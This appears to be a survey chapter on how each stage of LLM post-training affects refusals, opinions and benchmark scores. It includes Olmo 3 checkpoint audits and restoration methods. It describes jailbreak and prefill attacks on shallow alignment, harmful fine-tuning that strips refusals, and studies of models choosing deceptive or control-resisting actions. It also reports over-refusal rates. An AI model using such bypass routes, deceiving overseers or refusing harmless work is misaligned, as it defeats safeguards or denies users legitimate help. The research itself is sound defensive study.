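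Safety training lowers some models' benchmark scores much more than others'. Guo and colleagues gave two chat models an extra round of SFT on about 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 63.1, and its score on a test of school science fell by almost 10 points. Qwen2.5 7B lost only about half a point on MMLU and 3 points on the science test.

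Llama also lost more on MMLU when trained on more safety data, dropping 5.5 points with the larger dataset but only 2 with 256 examples. The 256 examples were already enough for an unsafe rate of zero on the researchers' main test. The larger dataset could not improve on that score, but it did make the refusals somewhat harder to remove later.

For reasoning models, the choice of safety training method can matter as much as the amount of data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained heavily for reasoning. GRPO lowered its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 93.0% to 88.0% and barely changed its unsafe rate. Another method made the model clearly safer and left its accuracy at 92.5%.

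### Safety data before post-training

If later training erodes refusals, developers could try to make the model more resistant before post-training begins. Lu and colleagues tested this with an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. All six copies then went through the same post-training.

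After SFT, which taught every copy to refuse, the web and safety copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. A difference appeared only with further training. DPO lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. In RLVR on an arithmetic task unrelated to safety, both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

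The safety text had to come last to be effective. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The refusal rate later fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came second and by 36 points when it came first, about as much as with web text alone.

Protection also depended on the amount of safety text relative to earlier pretraining. Safety text equal to 1% of the earlier tokens preserved about 9 points of the refusal rate. At 0.1%, it preserved about 3, with wide variation between runs, and at about 0.01% it preserved almost none. For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, far more than the 219 million distinct tokens the researchers had collected.

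The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points on tests of general ability. A separate classifier found little or no difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were. So the safety text seems to have done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse requests than to preserve an ability to avoid harm.

*Alignment Pretraining* studied how AI models behave when they could gain by deceiving people or resisting control. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. For one model, they added generated documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data. They tested each model on thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

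Before post-training, the standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Many of those documents described situations like the ones in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers had written no documents for. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the 45% rate only to 31%.

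All the models then went through SFT and DPO modelled on Olmo 3's. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. In the late version, the documents made up less than 0.1% of all the training data, a proportion at which Lu and colleagues saw little protection of refusals. The two studies measured different behaviour, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

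The added documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The test is much simpler than real work as an agent, because the model only picks one of two written options, though a similar method, model-spec midtraining, lowered misalignment in a simulated agent test. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety data dealt mainly with misuse by people. More extensive post-training aimed at the model's own conduct might have closed more of the gap.

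### Safety training as the last step

The other option is to repair safety after all other training. VibeThinker-3B is a good candidate because its unsafe rate was 15.4%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model its developers started from. Latif and colleagues tried to reverse the increase with only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless.

Their method uses evolution strategies, a form of trial and error that needs no gradients. At each step, the algorithm makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights and scores the copies' responses. It then updates the model's weights, θ, by

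θ_new = θ + α · g − α · λ · (θ − θ_start)

where g is an average of the noise, weighted towards the copies that scored well, and α is the step size. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values, θ_start, with a strength set by λ. Its purpose is to protect what the model already knows.

For a harmful request, three quarters of the reward depended on the safety of the answer and one quarter on the safety of the reasoning trace, so a refusal after a partly harmful trace scored lower than one after a safe trace. For a harmless request, the reward depended on helpfulness, so refusing earned nothing. During training, the researchers used a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, which produced more safe responses to learn from. They removed this prompt for the test, in which the model responded to 200 harmful requests eight times each.

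| Model | Unsafe rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no pull towards the start | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with the pull | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The full method lowered the unsafe rate to about that of Qwen2.5-3B. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because the GRPO run used 1,000 different prompts and generated fewer responses in total.

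The restoration result is promising but preliminary. It comes from one model and one training run per method. The researchers had also checked earlier versions on the same 200 test requests, and they used the same Claude model to supply the training rewards and judge the test results. They had no adequate test of over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

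Scale AI measured both kinds of error when it added safety training to NVIDIA's finished model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) reports that SFT followed by DPO cut the model's risk score on 500 dangerous prompts from 25.8 to 15.3 but raised over-refusal on 500 harmless look-alikes from 8.0% to 12.5%. SFT alone had lowered the risk score to 20.8 without raising over-refusal, so the increase came from DPO. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond science questions did not drop.

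Scale used reinforcement learning to discourage another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from profiling people, such as by guessing which job applicants are foreign-born. The model went from declining 8% of such requests to 59%, and still completed 99.8% of matching lawful tasks. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas absent from the training data, one of them tenant screening.

Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells training data and evaluation services, and it published the work as part of a partnership with NVIDIA. It also wrote the safety data for Lightning and built both the benchmark of dangerous prompts and the profiling test. The results show that a late safety step can work on a model that has already had extensive post-training, but an independent test would give stronger evidence of how well it works.

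Fine-tuning a model after its safety step can undo that step, even when the new data are harmless. Guo and colleagues added refusals to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and both began with an unsafe rate of zero. After training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% for the version with 256 added safety examples and 59.6% for the version with about 10,000. Ten safety examples then brought the rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Repeating a small safety step after each round of fine-tuning would therefore need few examples, but with an open model, whoever does the fine-tuning would have to add that step.

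## Measuring what each stage changed

If a developer publishes the checkpoint from the end of each training stage, anyone can run the same tests on all of them and see which stage changed a behaviour. Testing only the finished model cannot show this. Ai2 published these checkpoints for Olmo 3, and its own researchers and an outside team have both tested them for safety, with partly conflicting results.

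### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

1. Run the same prompts on every checkpoint, including the base model where possible.
2. Keep the chat template, the judge and the decoding settings the same. Decoding settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.
3. Score harmful compliance, over-refusal and helpfulness separately.
4. To find out whether a stage caused a change, train the model again without that stage or without part of its data.

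Test settings can affect results more than a training stage does. Latif and colleagues, who audited Olmo 3, ran one checkpoint at several temperatures (higher temperatures make the choice of token more random). Its unsafe rate on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful prompts, was between 5.2% and 6.0% at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and 14.1% at 1.3. The choice of judge matters even more. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts, the final 7B Instruct model had an unsafe rate of 3.9% when judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24.1% when judged by the benchmark's own judge.

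Testers must also decide how to count missing answers. VibeThinker-3B reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7% without any change in the model.

K2-V2 Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, shows why one combined safety score is not enough. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, it scored 88.5 for safety, higher than any version of Olmo 3 Think. It refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, but it also refused 94.3% of the harmless ones.

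### Olmo 3's scores by stage

The table gives the developers' scores for three Olmo 3 models. AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted rate at which a judge prefers the model's answers, and IFEval and IFBench measure instruction following. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Checkpoint | AlpacaEval | IFEval | IFBench | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | SFT | 21.8 | 81.7 | 27.4 | 89.5 |
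| | DPO | 43.3 | 82.0 | 29.3 | 89.9 |
| | RLVR | 40.9 | 85.6 | 32.3 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | SFT | 42.2 | 87.7 | 29.7 | 92.1 |
| | DPO | 69.7 | 87.3 | 36.3 | 88.9 |
| | RLVR | 59.8 | 88.8 | 39.7 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | SFT | 43.9 | 77.9 | 30.0 | 65.8 |
| | DPO | 50.6 | 75.9 | 28.3 | 67.7 |
| | RLVR | 52.1 | 88.2 | 41.6 | 70.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement on AlpacaEval, nearly doubling the 7B Instruct model's win rate, but that model also became much more sycophantic during DPO. RLVR then lowered the 7B Instruct model's win rate by 2.4 points and the 32B Instruct model's by 9.9. Repeated AlpacaEval tests of the same model typically differ by about 1.2 points, so only the 7B model's loss is small. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of helpfulness. Ettinger and colleagues write that they do not love the style of high-scoring models, but that a small laboratory needs the attention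 a good score attracts.

Instruction following usually improved most during RLVR. The Think model's IFEval score rose by 12.3 points and its IFBench score by 13.3, after DPO had slightly lowered both. The exception is the 32B Instruct model on IFBench, which gained 6.6 points from DPO and 3.4 from RLVR. The RLVR data included many prompts with checkable constraints, so a higher IFEval score is unsurprising. The IFBench gains are stronger evidence of a general skill, because the developers did not use IFBench during development.

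The safety scores suggest that little changed after SFT. They do not show how much SFT contributed, because the developers left the base model out of their comparison of the stages.

### What the safety score averages away

The safety score is the average of six tests. WildJailbreak counts as one test, with its harmful and harmless halves weighted equally. The table gives the percentage of desirable responses from the 7B Instruct model.

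| Test | Desirable response | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoAnythingNow | refusing a jailbreak | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | refusing a jailbreak | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | refusing | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | answering | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| HarmBench | any safe response | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| WildGuard-Test | any safe response | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
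| XSTest | refusing or answering, as appropriate | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |

The average fell by only 1.9 points between SFT and RLVR, but the model's behaviour changed a good deal. Its refusal rate on the DoAnythingNow jailbreaks fell by 15 points, and its over-refusal rate on WildJailbreak fell from 11.9% to 2.0%. During DPO, its score fell by 8.4 points on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and rose by 8.3 points on the harmless ones, so the two changes almost cancelled out.

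Differences in scoring may partly explain why results improved on HarmBench but got worse on DoAnythingNow. A harmless reply that does not refuse counts as a success on HarmBench and a failure on DoAnythingNow.

A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind has not necessarily become worse at recognising harm. It may simply be readier to answer. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two by measuring discrimination as

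d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the WildJailbreak results, d′ is 2.05 after SFT, 2.40 after DPO and 2.55 after RLVR. By this measure, the model became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones even as it complied with more of the harmful ones. These values are approximate, because the harmless half has only 250 prompts and the formula assumes normal distributions.

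The same calculation suggests a less favourable reading of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose safety score rose sharply with extra reinforcement learning. Its refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose, from 0.3% to 7.7%. Its d′ barely changed, from 2.09 to 2.00, and its XSTest score fell by 2 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more readily. That is still a gain for users worried about misuse, but the average safety score does not show the increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

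### The outside audit

Latif and colleagues tested 12 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. Each checkpoint gave one response per prompt at temperature 0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe. A loading error removed four of the SORRY-Bench prompts, leaving 436. The table gives the percentage of final answers judged unsafe.

| Checkpoint | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench, benchmark's own judge |
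|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.4 | 39.0 | 55.4 |
| Instruct, SFT | 4.8 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, DPO | 8.9 | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, RLVR | 9.8 | 3.9 | 24.1 |
| Think, SFT | 13.8 | 8.9 | 34.9 |
| Think, DPO | 18.2 | 12.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, RLVR | 15.3 | 7.6 | 34.6 |

The SFT checkpoints were far safer than the base model. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both sets of prompts and under both judges. RLVR then lowered the rate in most cases, but raised it slightly for the Instruct model on AILuminate.

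Some of these differences are based on very few responses. The three Instruct rates on SORRY-Bench correspond to 13, 23 and 17 unsafe answers. When Latif and colleagues retested the SFT checkpoint with the same settings, its rate rose from 3.0% to 3.9%, as large a difference as that between the SFT and final checkpoints. Only 63% of the responses were identical in the two runs, even though temperature 0 is meant to remove randomness. The increase on AILuminate from 4.8% to 9.8% is much harder to attribute to noise, because it represents about 60 extra unsafe answers and the two runs on that benchmark differed by only 0.6 points.

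The developers' and auditors' results for the Instruct model are closer than their headline figures suggest. The developers' average rose by 0.4 points during DPO, but scores on two of the jailbreak tests it includes fell sharply. The model's score on StrongREJECT, which the developers had kept out of development, also fell, from 93.5 to 89.2 and then to 88.1. These declines agree with the audit. The gains that offset the jailbreak losses in the average came partly from harmless prompts, and the audit did not test whether the model wrongly refused such prompts.

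For the Think model, the developers' results conflict with the audit. During DPO, the developers' HarmBench score rose from 67.8 to 72.7, and refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 23.4% to 27.5%, but the audit found more unsafe answers after this stage than before it. The choice of Claude as judge cannot fully explain the conflict, because the increase in unsafe answers was even larger with SORRY-Bench's own judge.

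Several other differences could be responsible. The developers sampled at temperature 0.7, averaged three runs and labelled responses with the WildGuard classifier. Their tests also rely heavily on jailbreaks, whereas the audit used SORRY-Bench's original prompts rather than its disguised versions. But many HarmBench prompts are also undisguised, and the HarmBench score improved. Running both sets of prompts with the same judge and settings would show which difference matters.

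### What else changes between two checkpoints

The difference between two checkpoints combines the effects of the algorithm, the dataset, the starting point and the choice among candidate models, so it does not measure what SFT, DPO or RLVR does in general.

The starting point matters most when comparing Olmo's base and Instruct models, because Ettinger and colleagues began Instruct training from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. The fall on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 3.0% therefore covers two rounds of SFT, and the model had already reached 8.9% after the first. The prompts also differed, since Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text and the later checkpoints a chat template. They allowed the Think models 12,000 tokens per response and the Instruct models only 1,024, which complicates comparisons between the branches.

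The developers chose among candidate models using the same tests on which they report results. They used these tests to tune learning rates and dataset sizes, and ran RLVR for the Instruct model from two DPO candidates. The published scores are those of the selected candidates, so they may be somewhat too high. The figures for variation between test runs do not account for this, because they come from repeatedly testing finished models, not from retraining them.

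A stage can also have opposite effects depending on what came before it. When the developers tested skipping DPO for the 7B Think model, RLVR raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 70.7 directly after SFT, but lowered it from 75.1 to 73.4 after DPO. LiveCodeBench scores vary little when a model is retested, but each result comes from a single training run.

Five of the audited checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison of datasets. Ai2 trained each one by applying reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo base model, with no SFT or DPO, and varied only the kind of task.

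| Tasks in reinforcement learning | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixture | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

The same algorithm made the model much safer with one dataset and less safe with another. None of these datasets was about safety. But the low rate after instruction-following training may not reflect refusals. A model that learns to satisfy formal constraints might write text too empty to help anyone, and the audit did not measure helpfulness.

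### Training again with something left out

Removing part of the data and retraining is a more direct test of cause. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the preference data for an Olmo Instruct model in development. The table gives scores on HumanEval+, a programming test, and on two tests from the earlier comparison.

| Preference data | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 68.5 | 45.4 | 79.3 |
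| Without code prompts | 65.9 | 40.6 | 75.8 |
| Without instruction-following prompts | 48.3 | 34.8 | 75.2 |
| Without safety prompts | 51.0 | 35.4 | 74.7 |
| With extra code prompts | 51.7 | 36.3 | 76.0 |

Removing the safety prompts hurt programming far more than removing the code prompts did, and adding code prompts also made programming worse. A prompt's subject is evidently a poor guide to what the model learns from it. Someone who saw only the standard mixture would probably have credited the code prompts with the programming score. The experiment included no safety test, so it doesn't show how the safety prompts affected safety.

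Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production models with versions that skipped the later stages of post-training. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only SFT on the usual Gemini data. The SFT-only and production models answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones at very similar rates. They also behaved similarly in alignment dilemmas and in a programming task that gave them a chance to cheat.

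This is stronger evidence for the importance of SFT than the Olmo checkpoints provide, because the researchers compared models with and without the later training and used far more capable models. The later training left these properties roughly unchanged. The comparison does not separate SFT from pretraining, and the researchers attribute the properties to both together. They also warn against extending the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The result would not hold for Olmo 3.1, where longer reinforcement learning substantially changed the model's refusals.

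*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that when SFT is the source of an unwanted behaviour, removing the examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. The dataset may therefore still be the cause even if filtering fails, because the signal may be spread across examples that look unrelated, as it was in Olmo's sycophancy data.

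### Tracing a model's opinions through training

Post-training can shape behaviours other than refusals. Two studies tracked the opinions models express, using training runs designed for the purpose instead of released checkpoints.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used SFT first, then one of three preference methods: PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic. The change in a stance s between two checkpoints is

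drift(s) = average probability of s at the later checkpoint − average probability of s at the earlier one

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to instil opinions, but each shift matched the most common stance in its dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

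Bhatia and colleagues' figures for preference training are more mixed than their conclusion that training on two standard datasets changed little. On UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both shifts are larger than the one they report for Alpaca on immigration.

Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets usually take the same stance, so the pairs teach the model little about opinions. To test this, they generated a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive responses as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition. PPO's KL penalty seems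 to explain its small effect, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Preference training can change a model's opinions, but only if the paired responses differ in opinion and the method lets the model change enough.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether the order of the stages matters. They took multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. From these they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways:

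- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced training set, so the opinions in the data varied only in the last stage. The researchers measured the outcome as

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. Suppose that 70% of the training answers are Democratic and that the trained model gives 90 Democratic answers and 10 Republican ones. Agreement is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

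All five sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered with different wording. The effect was strongest for SFT alone and for the sequences ending in DPO, and weakest for SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. The order of the last two stages mattered, plausibly because DPO makes the model confident, so most of its answers in a group are the same and it has little to learn from in a later GRPO stage. DPO does not have this limit when it comes last. The imbalance also affected answers to questions outside the training data, but less strongly.

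The researchers then tried to remove an opinion that a Llama 3.1 8B model had learned. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought agreement back to 0.5 from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left agreement close to its starting level, and reversing a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting points, no mixture restored the balance in the sequences that included GRPO.

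Models with the same final preference differed in how easily their answers could be changed. Liu and colleagues applied an intervention called Override, which is meant to change a model's answers while it is in use. Models that had leaned Republican since the first stage changed 2% of their answers, while models that had started neutral and become Republican in the second stage changed 10%. Testing only the finished models would not have shown that they acquired the preference at different stages.

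Both studies found that SFT sets opinions easily and that later methods tend to preserve them. They differ on how much preference training matters, mainly because Liu and colleagues deliberately put opposing opinions into the data, while standard preference datasets contain few of these contrasts. Neither study measured refusals, and multiple-choice answers are much simpler than the long responses in which most safety failures occur.

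### How much of the textbook division holds up

Olmo 3 supports the idea that preference training makes answers more appealing and RLVR improves checkable skills, but preference training also improved checkable skills. DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's score on MATH, a mathematics test, from 65.1 to 79.6, and RLVR then added 7.7 points, about half as much. RLVR contributed more than DPO on harder problems. On the AIME 2025 competition, DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's score by 15 points to 23.3, and RLVR then raised it to 57.9.

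SFT does more than the textbook describes. It teaches the response format, but Olmo's unsafe rate also fell most during SFT. Pretraining and SFT together largely determined Gemini's safety behaviour, and SFT set the opinions of the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained.

Olmo and Gemini had acquired most of their measured safety by the end of SFT, so these measurements do not support the idea that safety arrives in a final stage, although a separate safety stage can work. Stages after SFT can still raise or lower safety, even when their data have little to do with it, so a developer who tests for safety only after the "safety stage" may miss the stage that weakened it.

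## Where safety training fails to carry over

A model that refuses nearly every harmful request in a test can still behave unsafely when conditions change. Starting the response with a different word can be enough, and so can moving from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with tools.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They call this shallow safety alignment.

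They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, using 330 harmful requests. For each request x, they had another model write a harmful answer h. They then gave the chat model and the base model the same request and the same beginning of that answer, and measured how much the two models disagreed about the next token:

divergence at position k = KL( π_chat(next token | x, h_<k) ‖ π_base(next token | x, h_<k) )

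where h_<k is the part of the answer before position k. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

A model can reach a low rate of unsafe responses by changing only how its responses begin. Llama 2 Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. The base models, which had no safety training, also mostly went on to refuse when the researchers started the response for them with such phrases.

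| Opening supplied | Unsafe rate, Llama 2 7B base | Unsafe rate, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Ordinary tests miss the problem because a harmful answer can become rare even if only its first token has become less likely. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training lowers the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, so the model looks safe. But if anything puts the first token in place, the rest still follows with probability 0.8.

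Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama 2 Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of the requests when given five tokens and for 57.0% when given 40. Other attacks also work by making a refusal less likely at the start of the response.

One possible explanation for this failure is that ordinary demonstrations contain almost no examples of a model recovering after it has started a harmful response. Reinforcement learning rarely teaches this recovery either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

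### Training a model to recover

The proposed remedy is to add such examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal from there:

loss = −α · average log p(r | x, h_≤k) − (1 − α) · average log p(y′ | x′)

The loss excludes the harmful tokens, so the model does not learn to write them. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless requests x′ paired with the original model's responses y′, to keep the model from changing how it answers them. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful examples and set α to 0.2.

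| Attack on Llama 2 Chat | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The first two rows are the least surprising, because the training examples closely resemble the attack. The other two are better evidence that recovery training helps more generally, though the last attack still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by about 2 points, and its MMLU score hardly changed. Meta has not released its training pipeline, so the researchers added these examples to a finished model and could not test them as part of the original safety training.

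Shallow alignment also helps explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, its unsafe rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Recovery training did not prevent this. A different loss, which restrains changes to the opening tokens, did:

loss = − Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log [ π(y_t) / π_start(y_t) ] )

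Here π(y_t) is the current probability of token t given everything before it, and π_start(y_t) is its probability before fine-tuning. Each token's ordinary SFT update is multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable, and it shrinks faster when β_t is larger. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is 2.7 times as probable as it was before fine-tuning, its weight is 0.24 if β_t is 2 and 0.95 if β_t is 0.1.

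With this loss, training on the same 100 harmful examples raised the unsafe rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary SFT. The model could still learn harmless tasks. After training to summarise conversations, it scored 50.1 on that task with the new loss and 51.7 without it, and its unsafe rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by about 4 points, but Gemma's did not fall. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but it doesn't protect models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss.

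### Later evidence on depth

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a later paper by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also reports that the later positions of a response barely change from the base model, and traces this to how safety learning proceeds during training.

Reordering the training data can apparently also deepen the effect of safety training. Kumar and colleagues ordered preference pairs from easy to hard, without adding recovery examples of the kind Qi's team used. They then measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the ordered version. They think this stronger suppression explains why their models better resisted attacks that supply the beginning of an answer.

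There is also evidence that a model can still detect harm after it has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes current models as having "strong but shallow alignment", which collapses once a harmful answer is under way. But when the researchers inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response, the model's internal state at those markers clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and the difference grew as the response went on. The information needed to refuse was still there, as it was in the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues probed. This makes a defence possible without retraining, because software can check the model's state at such markers while the model writes.

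### Thinking mode at fixed weights

A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace first, so its response does not open with a refusal. It is hard to tell from two different models whether this makes it less safe, but Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its thinking mode on or off without changing the weights.

Latif and colleagues gave the same harmful prompts to four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. The last column covers only prompts for which the model reached a final answer in both modes.

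| Model size | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on | Difference, prompts answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The differences were statistically significant at the three smaller sizes but not at 8B (p = 0.0535). Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, compliance was also higher at every size when thinking was on.

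These figures cover only final answers. When the researchers also counted responses with a harmful trace, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points, and the increase was clear at all four model sizes. Some of that increase is expected, because a trace adds text that can contain harmful content. The increase still matters for open models, whose users can read the trace.

Rewording the requests affected compliance much more than thinking did. The researchers tried 20 styles of rewording and recorded the most effective one for each model. With that style, the Qwen3 models of different sizes complied with 92.6% to 95.3% of requests with thinking off and 97.9% to 99.1% with thinking on. These are worst-case rates, but they show that a model that has learned to refuse a request in one wording can still comply when it is reworded.

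The results seem to conflict with those from deliberative alignment, in which reasoning about a safety specification helped o1 resist jailbreaks. The likely explanation is that training mainly on mathematics and programming teaches a model to reason about how to complete a task, while training on safety rules teaches it to reason about whether to do the task at all. Latif's team suggests a conflict of this kind but did not identify a cause.

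The content of the reasoning seems to matter, since Nguyen and colleagues usually got safer models from SFT on reasoning about safety than from plain SFT. A general ability to reason does not guarantee the same benefit.

### What safety training protects against

A model's refusal of harmful requests may have little to do with how it behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. An experiment at OpenAI tested this by comparing GPT-4o with a helpful-only version of it.

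In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They used 6,000 questions in each area and trained separate models on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

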